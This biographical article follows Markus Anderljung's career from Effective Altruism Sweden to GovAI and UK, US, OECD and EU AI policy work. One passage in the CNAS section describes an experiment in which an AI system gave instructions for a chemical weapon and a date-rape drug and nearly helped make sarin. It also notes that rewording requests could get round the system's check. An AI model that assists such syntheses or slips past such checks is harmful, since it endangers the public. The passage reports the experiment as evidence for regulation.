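# Markus Anderljung's career: from effective altruism organising in Sweden to director of policy and research at GovAI

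## Cambridge, consulting and Effective Altruism Sweden

Markus Anderljung is a Swedish researcher who directs policy and research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit that studies what governments and AI companies should do about advanced AI. Before joining GovAI, he studied the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, worked as a management consultant and ran Effective Altruism Sweden, a national organisation in Stockholm.

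Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how people can do the most good with their money or careers. Many of its members also hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Creating a better future* gives the usual argument: the future might be very long, so far more people may live in it than are alive now, and someone who gives people equal weight regardless of when they are born has strong reason to care how it goes. This is why longtermists worry so much about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential.

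AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, guessed that the term covered all non-technical work on AI risk. Anderljung called that "basically my favourite definition" in *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*, though he granted that defining a field by what it leaves out is not very satisfying.

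### From Cambridge to EY

Anderljung holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in the history and philosophy of science from Cambridge, according to the introduction to his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism. He concentrated on evidence-based policy and the philosophy of economics, according to Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat*, his published conversation with the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel. That conversation is the fullest account he has given of his early career.

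He told Garfinkel that he came to effective altruism at university, around 2011 to 2013, through groups including Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. He already thought that something like longtermism was true, but he doubted that anyone could do much about it when it came to new technologies. It took him a few years to be convinced otherwise.

In 2016 he graduated, moved back to Sweden and became a management consultant to build "career capital", meaning skills and reputation he could use in later work. He enjoyed the job, but after a while he felt that he was learning more slowly and could do more for the causes he cared about. He did not name the firm to Garfinkel, but his Lawfare author biography, *Markus Anderljung*, lists him as a former Senior Consultant at EY Sweden, an accounting and consulting firm.

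He remembers "a few years" of consulting, but he had only one to two years between graduating from Cambridge in 2016 and starting his Swedish post in early 2018. The grant that paid for the post went out on 15 January 2018, and on 2 February he introduced himself on the Forum as Effective Altruism Sweden's full-time employee for the coming year. If he finished at Cambridge in the summer, the gap was about a year and a half. Perhaps he was rounding up in conversation, or had done some consulting before he graduated.

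The consulting also overlapped with organising. People in Sweden who wanted to build the movement began to meet in 2015, and Anderljung writes of them as "we". They first held meet-ups, mostly in Stockholm, and started student groups at Stockholm University, the Stockholm School of Economics and the Royal Institute of Technology. They founded Effective Altruism Sweden in September 2016, when they thought they had enough momentum, and a committee of five ran it through 2017. In its first year the organisation hosted a talk by Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, for about 180 people. Its members also gave six outside lectures, including one at Almedalen, the yearly gathering of Swedish politicians and lobbyists.

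### The grant of January 2018

Anderljung first applied to EA Grants, a programme for small projects, and narrowly missed selection. EA Funds' *December 2017* (2017), which is unsigned, briefly records how he was then funded. Its writer discussed some of the near misses with MacAskill, who recommended funding Anderljung based on his record of community building at Cambridge and in Sweden and on a conversation between the two men. The writer then read Anderljung's application, which included a short description of his plans, a CV and past work, and was inclined to agree. The grant was $83,264.

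The unnamed writer was almost certainly Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. The money came from the EA Community Fund, which pooled donations to build the movement. *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), a critical Forum post from that July, identifies Beckstead as the fund's manager and the Swedish grant of about $83,000 as the only one it had made. In *July 2018*, Beckstead (2018) himself signed off the fund's next round, which went to established organisations: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Founders Pledge.

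So a one-person post in Stockholm was an unusual grant for this fund. In an update that April, which the critical post reprints, Beckstead wrote that he lacked the time to vet small new projects and rarely gave much thought to unsolicited proposals unless they came with "a strong recommendation from a trusted source". Anderljung had such a recommendation. He later said that he had sent in a proposal, but that the decision had rested mainly on trust and first-hand knowledge of his earlier work. He thought this was a good rule of thumb for funding community builders, though not one that could scale.

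The grant is good evidence of his standing in the movement by the end of 2017, but much weaker evidence that his plans for the money were good, because he published them in detail only after the payment.

### The plan for 2018

Anderljung posted that plan so that readers could find the mistakes in it, and he marked the questions he was least sure about. He saw four openings in Sweden: ordinary community building, startups, politics and existential risk. The country already did fairly well at community building, ranking seventh in the world for Giving What We Can pledgers per head. Stockholm had a large startup scene and a new foundation, Norrsken, with at least $50 million and a declared belief in effective altruism. Several of the best-known researchers on existential risk were Swedes, among them Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark, Anders Sandberg and Olle Häggström, and two Swedish bodies, the Institute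 for Future Studies and the Global Challenges Foundation, already worked on such questions.

He used the sales funnel as a model for his community work. People first hear of effective altruism (awareness), then learn what it involves (knowledge), and a few go on to give money, change career or run a project (action). Each stage needs its own events. A reading group or a two-hour introduction suits the knowledge stage, while a career workshop suits the action stage and may go better in somebody's living room, which would feel too personal to a newcomer.

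Effective Altruism Sweden had been shifting its effort towards getting people to act on the ideas of effective altruism, and Anderljung wanted to continue this. In his experience, even people who agreed with the ideas immediately seldom did much about them without other people's company and some encouragement. He admitted that this was weak evidence for such an important choice. When a commenter suggested finding out where people dropped out, he agreed and said that the organisation had only anecdotes, not data. He promised to track attendance and membership and to connect them with career changes and donations.

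Another commenter worried that one paid organiser might make the volunteers feel like juniors. Anderljung took the point seriously, "especially in a Scandinavian context" where people expect to decide by consensus. He thought openness about the money was the best protection, and added that volunteers had become more active since he started full-time.

Politics was the bolder part, since effective altruists had mostly avoided it for fear that the public would come to see the movement as partisan or odd. Anderljung argued that a small country was the place to try it, because politicians there are closer to the public. A campaign therefore has a better chance of succeeding, and its organisers learn sooner whether it works. If a campaign fails, the embarrassment stays mostly within the Swedish-speaking world. If it succeeds, the policy is easier to promote abroad because a country has already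 adopted it.

The argument about containing the damage is the most convincing of these, because it holds however the campaign turns out. The other two depend on further assumptions. An experiment in Sweden, for instance, is useful elsewhere only if its lessons apply there, and before the end of 2018 Anderljung had become less confident that they would.

He also described two projects he had turned down and offered them to anyone who wanted them. The first was an outside check on the movement's claims. One version would examine popular statements such as "some charities are 1000x more effective than others". A more demanding version would involve picking a charity recommendation at random, looking for errors in its calculations and checking whether the studies it cited supported it. He thought this could be quite valuable, but did not see why a Swedish group would be especially good at it.

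The second was a ranking of Swedish parties by the quality of their aid policies. Groups in Switzerland and Norway had tried similar things, and the Norwegian aid minister had discussed one group's suggestions at an event. Anderljung expected a ranking to work more by getting politicians' attention than by swaying voters. For that, it would need reputable academics to lend it credibility, but the earlier local groups had done all the work themselves. He doesn't fully explain why he dropped the idea.

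### A voice for future generations

He chose a project called the Representation of Future Generations. People not yet born cannot vote, so politicians have little reason to consider them. The project aimed to find a mechanism in the Swedish political system to correct this. Anderljung also wanted the project to give researchers on existential risk, who mostly tried to influence other scientists and companies, a way to get their findings to lawmakers.

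The model was Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group on Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of members of parliament. Students at Cambridge and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had helped create it in November 2017. FDSD, a British foundation that works on democracy and sustainable development, traces the group largely to a 2017 CSER paper on how British policy-making could represent future people. CSER also provided the group's secretariat, which gave the centre's researchers an ongoing connection to the politicians.

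Anderljung set out what would have to happen for a Swedish version to do any good, and got his three failure modes by turning each step round:

- Nobody sets up a mechanism, or it does not last.
- The mechanism lasts but has no effect on policy.
- It affects policy for the worse.

Anderljung saw a warning in Israel's Commission for Future Generations, which the Israeli parliament created in 2001. As he described it, the commission covered 12 policy areas and could both initiate bills and veto laws that went against the interests of later generations. Parliament gave it five years and then declined to renew it, officially because of its cost, though there were signs that members thought it had too much authority. British researchers had concluded that bodies with informal influence last longer than bodies with formal powers, and Anderljung agreed.

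But this remedy makes the second failure more likely. A body that can only advise is easy to keep but also easy to ignore, which Anderljung called "a substantial risk". The second and third failures also depended on whether research on existential risk was mature enough to recommend anything. If it was not, even a well-placed mechanism would have nothing to propose, or might propose something harmful. He listed this among the open questions on which the whole project depended. It seems the most fundamental of them, because skill in Swedish politics could not settle it.

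Kristina Persson became Sweden's minister for strategic development in October 2014 and led a council on future issues. A reshuffle in May 2016 abolished both her post and the council. A Future Commission replaced the council, but Anderljung could not find out what it had done since. He suspected that such bodies had suffered because governments created them, which tied them to particular parties.

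Anderljung also planned around Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2018. Until then, politicians and journalists would be busy with taxes, immigration and schools. Many members of parliament would change jobs afterwards, and any interest a campaigner had raised among them would be lost. He therefore planned to spend the months before the election on research, interviews and a working group, and to go public after it. He thought he could carry out the project with volunteers, "although with a high chance of failure".

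### What became of it

Anderljung and Signe Savén reported on the project later in 2018 in *Representation for future generations in Sweden*. The team had studied what other countries had tried, interviewed more than 20 politicians, researchers and campaigners, and settled on five recommendations. They judged each option by whether Sweden could realistically adopt it, and whether it would last, change policy, and have the money and expertise to do so sensibly.

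The team proposed a Future Commission in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, which would begin by monitoring the country's climate law and its progress on the UN's development goals. This starting point was partly tactical, because far more people cared about climate than about technological catastrophe, and a commission that won their support could take up catastrophe later. The team also proposed an ombudsman for future generations, similar to Sweden's ombudsman for children, which it thought would be effective and durable but hard to get. A cross-party network of members of parliament would be cheap and achievable but might not last. The team also wanted lawmakers to consider future generations throughout the legislative process, and civil society to press them to do so.

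The team did some of its public work sooner than the plan had suggested. It noticed that the Riksdag was about to vote on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, and published an article supporting a ban in the newspaper *Dagens Samhälle* with Sandberg, Tegmark, Häggström and Carin Ism of the Global Challenges Foundation. The team also published an opinion piece on its recommendations and met members of parliament. Persson, the former minister, joined its expert group.

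The Network of Institutions for Future Generations' *Acting Today for a Better Tomorrow* (2018) covers the project up to the end of that year. The network is an informal association of ombudsmen, commissioners and similar national bodies. Its report mentions a seminar with Sandberg at Almedalen and a panel of youth politicians before the election. It also says that several members of parliament had expressed interest in joining a cross-party network, which the project hoped to create in 2019. This is the most promising result on record, but the report records no firmer commitment. The entry is also the team's own account, written by Denise Ferreras, who led the project by then.

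No record has turned up that the network was formed or that the Riksdag adopted any of the five proposals. The effort seems to have met the first failure mode on Anderljung's list, at least in the years for which any account exists. EA Forum's *Projekt Framtid* describes "Project Future", an Effective Altruism Sweden project from after his time in the job that promotes reforms in the Swedish Parliament for the same purpose.

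He had also hoped that the project would teach the movement something, and it had more success there. Savén and Anderljung advised other groups to consult experts before approaching politicians, since a clumsy campaign could do harm. In hindsight, they would have done more to gauge interest among members of parliament before starting, and they thought they had underestimated how much local context matters. People had told them that British members of parliament do not have the same amount of power as Swedish ones. This lesson is useful, but it also weakens the case for Sweden as a testing ground, because if a British model fits Sweden imperfectly, a Swedish result will be an uncertain guide for other countries.

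Less is recorded about the rest of the plan. Anderljung had thought a Scandinavian conference fairly likely, and Effective Altruism announced EAGx Nordics, a conference for 150 people, for 5 to 7 April 2019. No published figures show whether the shift towards the action end of the funnel led to more career changes or donations. Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Community Building Grants* records that the organisation's grant was renewed in early 2019 to cover one full-time post for 12 months, which suggests that the funder was satisfied with the first year.

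No source names Anderljung's immediate successor in that post. On his undated personal page, *Vilhelm Skoglund*, Skoglund calls himself secretary-general of Effective Altruism Sweden. Wasteson Wallén gives his title as executive director in *Emil Wasteson Wallén*. An Emil Wasteson, presumably the same man, was on the 2018 future generations team. If so, the project trained at least one later leader, one of the benefits Anderljung had hoped for. The group was still active years later. EA Sweden published a survey of 73 members with its plans for 2024, and 51% were interested in AI safety, more than in any other cause.

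Anderljung told Garfinkel in the Effective Altruism conversation that after about a year in the post, he became convinced he could do more with his career outside Sweden. He thought his advantage lay in being a management consultant who also understood the research, so he applied to organisations that might need such a person for operations and recruitment. One of them, GovAI, hired him.

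## Joining GovAI at Oxford and helping it become independent

GovAI was a small group inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford when Anderljung joined. Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to work on big-picture questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. FHI first concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement. It turned to AI after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the AI chapter grew too large. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller. By Sandberg's account, the institute liked to take up neglected topics early, shelter them from ordinary academic pressures and leave them once a field had formed.

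AI governance was one of these topics. GovAI traces its origins to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016, and to Oxford's Governance of AI Program, which followed in 2017. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford working on the international politics of AI, founded GovAI in 2018 as the successor to both. In its 2018 annual report, GovAI explained that the name "Center for the Governance of AI" was partly meant to signal growth, so the founding was to some extent a renaming. This may be why GovAI (2026) now says it was founded at Yale in 2016.

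GovAI had five full-time researchers at the end of 2018. Dafoe called the governance of AI "the most important global issue of the coming decades", but Anderljung told Garfinkel in the Effective Altruism conversation that when he applied, he saw it as "just part of a broader class of areas that seemed useful".

### Project manager

No source gives the exact day he started, but the 2018 annual report suggests he joined around the end of that year. It describes him and Jade Leung as "two recent hires" who together filled one and a half project manager posts, and it ends by looking forward to 2019. The timing also fits his account of spending about a year in the Swedish job. It is unclear whether he or Leung worked half-time, though Leung was still finishing her Oxford doctorate. By May 2019 he was running GovAI's public seminars, and Oxford Talks lists him as host for Richard Danzig, a former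 US Navy secretary, and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

Anderljung's job as project manager was broad. He said he spent most of his time trying to build an organisation that did the best research, and much of that time on recruitment. In its 2019 annual report, and again a year later, GovAI gave his address as the contact for fellowships, research posts, collaborations and senior visits. On its *Team* page, GovAI now credits Leung with having helped to "co-found and lead" the centre, which suggests that the two project managers had a good deal of say in running it.

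He talked most about the GovAI Fellowship, which paid people to spend three months on their own research project as a way into the field. He thought that since 2016 the field had failed to build institutions that gave newcomers a clear path. He estimated that comparable junior openings elsewhere, such as at DeepMind, OpenAI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, probably came to fewer than a dozen a year. The fellowship, which he put at ten places a year, would have roughly doubled the total.

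The first fellowship round, in the summer of 2019, drew over 250 applications for five places. GovAI planned both a spring and a summer cohort for 2020 but took seven fellows that year, fewer than planned and about 5% of applicants. The pandemic is a likely reason for the smaller intake, since Anderljung was unsure that spring whether fellows could come to Oxford.

He also hoped to have a team of a dozen researchers in Oxford within a few years. The core team grew from five to seven in 2019 and to nine in 2020, with a further 21 affiliates and collaborators. He was responsible for recruitment, but Dafoe's reputation and Open Philanthropy's money must also have contributed a lot to this steady growth.

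The dates of his next title are the hardest to establish. Lawfare and 80,000 Hours both describe him as a former deputy director of GovAI, but neither gives years, and the title never appears in GovAI's annual reports. He was still a project manager when he spoke to Garfinkel, apparently in the first half of 2020. When GovAI relaunched outside the university in October 2021, it introduced him as "Head of Policy and Research Fellow". He was most likely deputy director at some point between the two.

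### Moving into research

The second half of that 2021 title reflected a change in his work. He had told Garfinkel that he wanted GovAI to be able to give a solid answer when, for example, a company asked what its publication norms should be. Much of his own early research was about these norms, which are shared rules about what researchers release and when.

He wrote his first academic paper at GovAI as the second of three authors, with Aaron Tucker of Cornell and Dafoe. The paper examined how privacy, misuse and market concentration would change if AI systems could learn from much less data. Then, in the autumn of 2019, he and five colleagues surveyed people who work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, for a larger project.

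*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. Most published research on these researchers' opinions concerned forecasts of AI progress, and the team wanted to know what they thought about governance. It offered a $250 gift card to one respondent in ten, chosen by lottery, and 524 people (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. To keep the questionnaire short, the team showed each person a random selection of items from longer lists, such as five of 13 governance problems. The team could compare many of the answers with those of 2,000 American adults who had taken a similar survey in 2018.

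Researchers and the American public differed most on trust. On a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal), researchers gave the United Nations 1.74 and the public gave it 1.06. Researchers working in the United States trusted the US military less than the public did, giving it 0.73 against 1.56. Among researchers, 58% strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, which Anderljung's Swedish team had wanted to ban, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation took up work on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents risk nothing by saying so in a questionnaire, so this figure is a better measure of strong feeling than of how many would resign.

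Most respondents (59%) agreed that institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of a paper's possible harms before its release. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

The survey also found that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey, but the team had changed the definition of AI safety. The 2016 definition covered work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and gave long-term existential risk as an example. The new one described making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions, which is easier to agree with. Some of the rise may be real, but nobody can tell from these figures how much.

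The low response rate is also a weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found no worrying bias, although respondents were cited somewhat less and were more likely to be academics. The comparison used public facts such as workplace and citation counts, so it could not show whether people who already cared about governance were more willing to answer. The survey is still good evidence that many leading researchers held these views, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

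Anderljung was second of the paper's six authors and one of two corresponding authors, with Baobao Zhang of Cornell. He helped design the study, gathered the data with Zhang and helped write the paper, while Zhang and Noemi Dreksler did the analysis. He was also fifth of seven authors on a paper that used the same questionnaire to study where AI researchers want to live and work.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

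Anderljung got a chance to work on publication norms in practice in early 2020, when the NeurIPS conference announced that every paper must include a statement on its wider effects on society, good and bad. Many researchers had never written one. *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* offered them unofficial help. Anderljung was the second of its seven authors, after Ashurst. The others included Dafoe and Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The group hoped that regular practice would gradually make machine learning researchers better at thinking about governance.

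GovAI counted over 14,000 views of the guide, more than the roughly 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference that year. The guide reached far beyond the small circle of people who worked on AI governance, but the view count doesn't measure how many people read it or wrote better statements as a result.

The same group was much less sure that the requirement itself would work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst et al., 2021), a *Nature Machine Intelligence* article with Anderljung as third of six authors, compared it with older ways of overseeing research. University ethics boards review a project before it starts, but look mostly at harm to participants. Funders also ask early and consider wider effects, but their forms tend to encourage applicants to describe only benefits. NeurIPS asked nearly everyone about both good and bad wider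 effects, but only after the research was finished, when authors could no longer easily change it.

A British funder had also set a discouraging precedent when it asked nanoscience researchers to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their proposed work. Very few discussed the environment and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about small matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

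Prunkl and colleagues expected similar problems at NeurIPS, with vague or biased statements, resentful authors, and a false sense of security where a statement left out a risk. They also worried that researchers would come to see ethics as a formality to complete at the end. But they saw a benefit in earlier warning, because the people who build a method are well placed to see its limits and likely uses, and policymakers usually hear about a technology late. The article therefore recommended clearer guidance, more openness about how reviewers judge the statements, incentives to take them seriously, and a public debate on whether to keep them.

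In the requirement's first year, NeurIPS sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Carolyn Ashurst, Emmie Hine, Paul Sedille and Alexis Carlier collected all of that year's statements for other researchers to study, and thanked Anderljung for his input.

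The format did not last at NeurIPS, where it began. By 2023, a checklist there asked authors whether they had discussed possible harms, and they only had to answer yes, no or not applicable, according to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, a post by Jessica (2024) on a statistics blog. This was close to the box-ticking that Prunkl and colleagues had feared. By then the idea had spread to ICML, which had introduced its own impact statement.

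In his other work from these years, Anderljung also joined projects that someone else led. He was third of eight authors on a review of the US government's legal tools for shaping AI, and seventh of twelve on an article in *Science* about trustworthy AI development. In GovAI's annual lists for 2019 to 2021, he is listed first only once, on a Forum post of research ideas written with Carlier. One would expect this of a manager who was becoming a researcher, and it makes his individual contribution hard to isolate except in the survey.

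### Leaving Oxford

In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and that the group could not remain a university research centre unless he did. GovAI announced the outcome that summer in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. The group had already considered setting up a nonprofit, which would have less administration and more room for new activities, and most of its members worked outside Oxford. The announcement's writer promised to "help set up the organisation over the coming months" and listed five colleagues likely to be involved. Anderljung is not among them, which suggests that he wrote it.

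Dafoe was to stay on as co-leader. A reader immediately asked how a DeepMind employee could help lead a centre that studied regulation, when DeepMind's owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, has a large stake in how governments regulate AI. GovAI replied that most of its policy work had been cautious and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but thought it would probably have people step back from decisions in which they had a clear one. It was also aiming for a board on which neither industry, government nor academia held a majority.

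GovAI had left the university to keep Dafoe, its founder, as a leader. Within months, by the October relaunch, Ben Garfinkel was leading the organisation as acting director, and Dafoe had moved to a smaller role as president, advising it. GovAI gave no reason, but the change answered part of the objection.

EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence to June 2021, but the practical work took several months. In GovAI's review of the year, Garfinkel, who ran the newly independent organisation, gave particular credit for this work to Anderljung, head of strategy Carlier and head of operations Anne le Roux. They completed the exit from Oxford, redrew the management structure, produced a new website and branding, and raised $3.8 million. Garfinkel did not say who did which part, but this is the clearest credit anyone at GovAI gave Anderljung for organisational work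 in these years.

They also arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism to act as GovAI's fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering its money while it lacked a full legal structure of its own. Anderljung already knew the charity, which had supported his old post in Sweden. GovAI described the sponsorship as temporary, and it now has its own American nonprofit with a British subsidiary.

Garfinkel thanked five funders: Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and a donor who gave through Effective Giving. GovAI later removed a donor's name at the donor's request and, when a reader asked, said it was a nonprofit with funding from outside the AI industry.

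Open Philanthropy was by far the most important donor. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* describes a grant of $2,537,600 over two years, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism, for research and for training people to enter the field. If that grant was part of the $3.8 million, Open Philanthropy supplied about two thirds of the total. The European Research Council, a public funder that GovAI had thanked in 2020, was no longer on the list. After leaving the university, GovAI thus relied more heavily on a few donors, most of them close to effective altruism.

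In return, Garfinkel said, GovAI gained more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and new programmes. It immediately used this flexibility to advertise for a chief of staff and research fellows, and it planned a conference, student prizes and more advice to policymakers. The new organisation had its offices in the same Oxford building as FHI, which closed in 2024, more than two years after GovAI became independent.

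## Appointments outside GovAI: the UK Cabinet Office, CNAS, the OECD and the EU

Anderljung kept his job at GovAI after it left Oxford and took on four outside appointments. He was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office for much of 2022, and CNAS, a Washington think tank, made him a fellow in 2023. The OECD put him in an expert group, and the European Commission chose him as one of the experts who drafted its code of practice for AI companies. The Commission appointment was the only one in which he helped write rules that companies have since signed, and the Commission had the final decision on them.

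### The Cabinet Office

Anderljung joined the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy between British government departments, on secondment, a temporary posting away from his regular employer. According to 80,000 Hours, he was there for much of 2022 as a senior AI policy specialist, advising on how the UK should regulate AI.

The government he advised had three prime ministers that year. Boris Johnson resigned in the summer, Liz Truss served for 49 days, and Rishi Sunak took over a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

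Anderljung co-wrote one of the fullest accounts of British AI policy in this period. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the UK's approach to AI regulation up to the Labour government that took office in 2024. The three wrote it for GovAI, and Anderljung shares first authorship with Oliver Ritchie.

In July 2022, by their account, the government published a policy paper that left AI to the existing regulators. The regulators were to follow shared principles, concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", and prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens on companies. They were also to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself, so a medical regulator might check a diagnostic tool while nobody would check the general model it was built on. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, warned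 that regulators were short of AI expertise and money and coordinated poorly.

The white paper of March 2023 kept this approach. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) lists the white paper's aims as supporting innovation, dealing with risks and making the country an "AI superpower". ChatGPT had been out for four months. The government accepted that it had to think carefully about such general models but called specific rules for them "premature". Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat chair of the Lords' AI committee, predicted that the result would be "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators".

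No source credits Anderljung with any part of either document. The Office for Artificial Intelligence and its parent departments published them, not the Cabinet Office. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) described his secondment as past when it announced his next appointment on 1 March 2023, so he had left at least four weeks before the white paper appeared. As a specialist on this subject, he may well have commented on drafts, but the record shows only that he advised.

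British policy changed more after he left. In 2023, Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce on general AI models, hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. Sunak said the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", but he declined to "rush to regulate".

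By 2025 Anderljung was publicly arguing against the main principle of the 2022 paper. He and his co-authors think rules should cover the development of the most advanced systems as well as their use. Developers know more about their models than the businesses that build on them, and only developers can change the training data or teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. If much of the economy comes to depend on a handful of models, a fault in one could do widespread damage, as the failure of a large bank can. Ritchie and colleagues tell people who would regulate only uses that few industries work that way. An aircraft manufacturer has to meet safety standards even though airlines must also maintain the planes and pilots must fly them competently.

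They take two other objections more seriously. One is that rules might hold back economic growth. They answer that most of the gains will probably come from people using AI rather than from companies developing it, so careful rules for a few developers need not slow growth much. This is plausible as long as people in Britain can still get the best models. But Britain is a fairly small market, and a company might withdraw from it rather than meet demands that no other country makes.

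To reduce that danger, they propose a regulator with enforcement powers that sets broad principles on safety, cybersecurity and transparency and lets companies work out how to meet them. The rules might at first cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and should match companies' existing international commitments and EU requirements. The AI Safety Institute would probably stay separate from the regulator so that companies keep cooperating with the institute.

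The government has not acted on this. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but *Part 1* (2026), a guide by the law firm RPC, reported in June 2026 that the UK still had no AI-specific law and that ministers had not released even a draft bill. RPC apparently attributed the delay to a wish to stay in line with the United States. The 2025 proposals also do not show what Anderljung advised in 2022, before ChatGPT changed the debate.

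### The Center for a New American Security

CNAS is a Washington think tank that works on American defence and foreign policy. In March 2023 it appointed Anderljung to its Technology and National Security Program as an adjunct fellow, an outside expert who keeps his main job elsewhere. Martijn Rasser, the programme's director, said that AI was developing at "breakneck speed" and that experts who understood its benefits, costs and risks were needed just as urgently. He said Anderljung would help the programme develop practical policy recommendations.

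The CNAS post gives Anderljung, a researcher from a British organisation, a platform in Washington, where many of the decisions he cares about are made, but it carries no public authority. CNAS announced no end date, and its profile of him still lists him as a fellow, though under his earlier GovAI title, head of policy.

The clearest product of his connection with CNAS is *How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe*, an August 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs* that he wrote with Paul Scharre, a CNAS colleague who works on autonomous weapons. The article begins with an experiment from that April, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected an AI system to a hypothetical laboratory and asked it to make various substances. Given only the words "synthesize ibuprofen", the system worked out every step. It would also give instructions for a First World War chemical weapon and a date-rape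 drug. It nearly complied with a request to make sarin, a nerve gas, but stopped after an online search turned up the compound's history. The researchers were not reassured, because a user could get round this check by changing the terminology.

Anderljung and Scharre concluded that governments should regulate the most capable models, and that society should prepare for such abilities to spread anyway. The experiment is good evidence that safeguards were weak, since only a web search stopped the system from helping with sarin. It is weaker evidence that a catastrophe was near, because the laboratory was hypothetical and anyone with a recipe would still have to obtain the materials and do the chemistry. Ritchie and colleagues later cited studies suggesting that systems at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could slightly help a lay person carry out a biological attack but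 could not help an expert. They found the models of 2025 more worrying.

When 80,000 Hours asked him that year about a race with China, he said that competition between states had sometimes done good. He thought a country probably had to educate its people to keep up during the Industrial Revolution. With AI, he feared that the advantage might go to whoever built new systems fastest, even if they didn't know what those systems would do. Rival states also have no higher authority that could make them all slow down.

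### The OECD expert group

The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes statistics, policy advice and standards, including a set of AI principles from 2019. Anderljung belongs to its Expert Group on AI Futures, which looks at how AI might develop and how governments could prepare. This post is the least documented of the four, and his OECD profile gives no starting date and describes no particular contribution. The profile lists him under "Academia", although GovAI left its university in 2021. The OECD says that the opinions of the people it lists are not necessarily its official views. Members of the group can advise, but the OECD's member governments decide what to adopt.

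### The Brussels effect

Anderljung had studied the EU's AI rules well before he helped to draft any. While the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether it would change AI outside Europe too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford had given the name "Brussels effect" to the worldwide spread of EU rules. It can happen in two ways:

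- **De facto:** companies change the products they sell elsewhere, for example because one version for every market is cheaper than two.
- **De jure:** other governments adopt similar rules.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought that some effect of this kind was likely. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accepted in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that parts of the act would matter abroad, but he expected only a limited Brussels effect. Anderljung and Engler debated the question at an event, and the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published the transcript as *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte*. A later article, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, is more sceptical than Engler, suggesting that people who speak of a Brussels effect may exaggerate the act's influence and misunderstand how global standards develop, though it acknowledges that the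 evidence to settle the matter does not yet exist.

Anderljung still held this view in 2025, when he and his GovAI colleagues wrote that a Brussels effect in AI was more likely than a "London Effect" because the EU is the larger market. If ministers followed their advice to align Britain's rules with the EU's, that would produce a small de jure Brussels effect.

### Drafting the EU code of practice

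The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It places duties on every company that provides a general-purpose AI model, and further duties on those whose models could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. The EU currently presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many well-known models exceed this threshold, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice was to spell out how companies could meet them.

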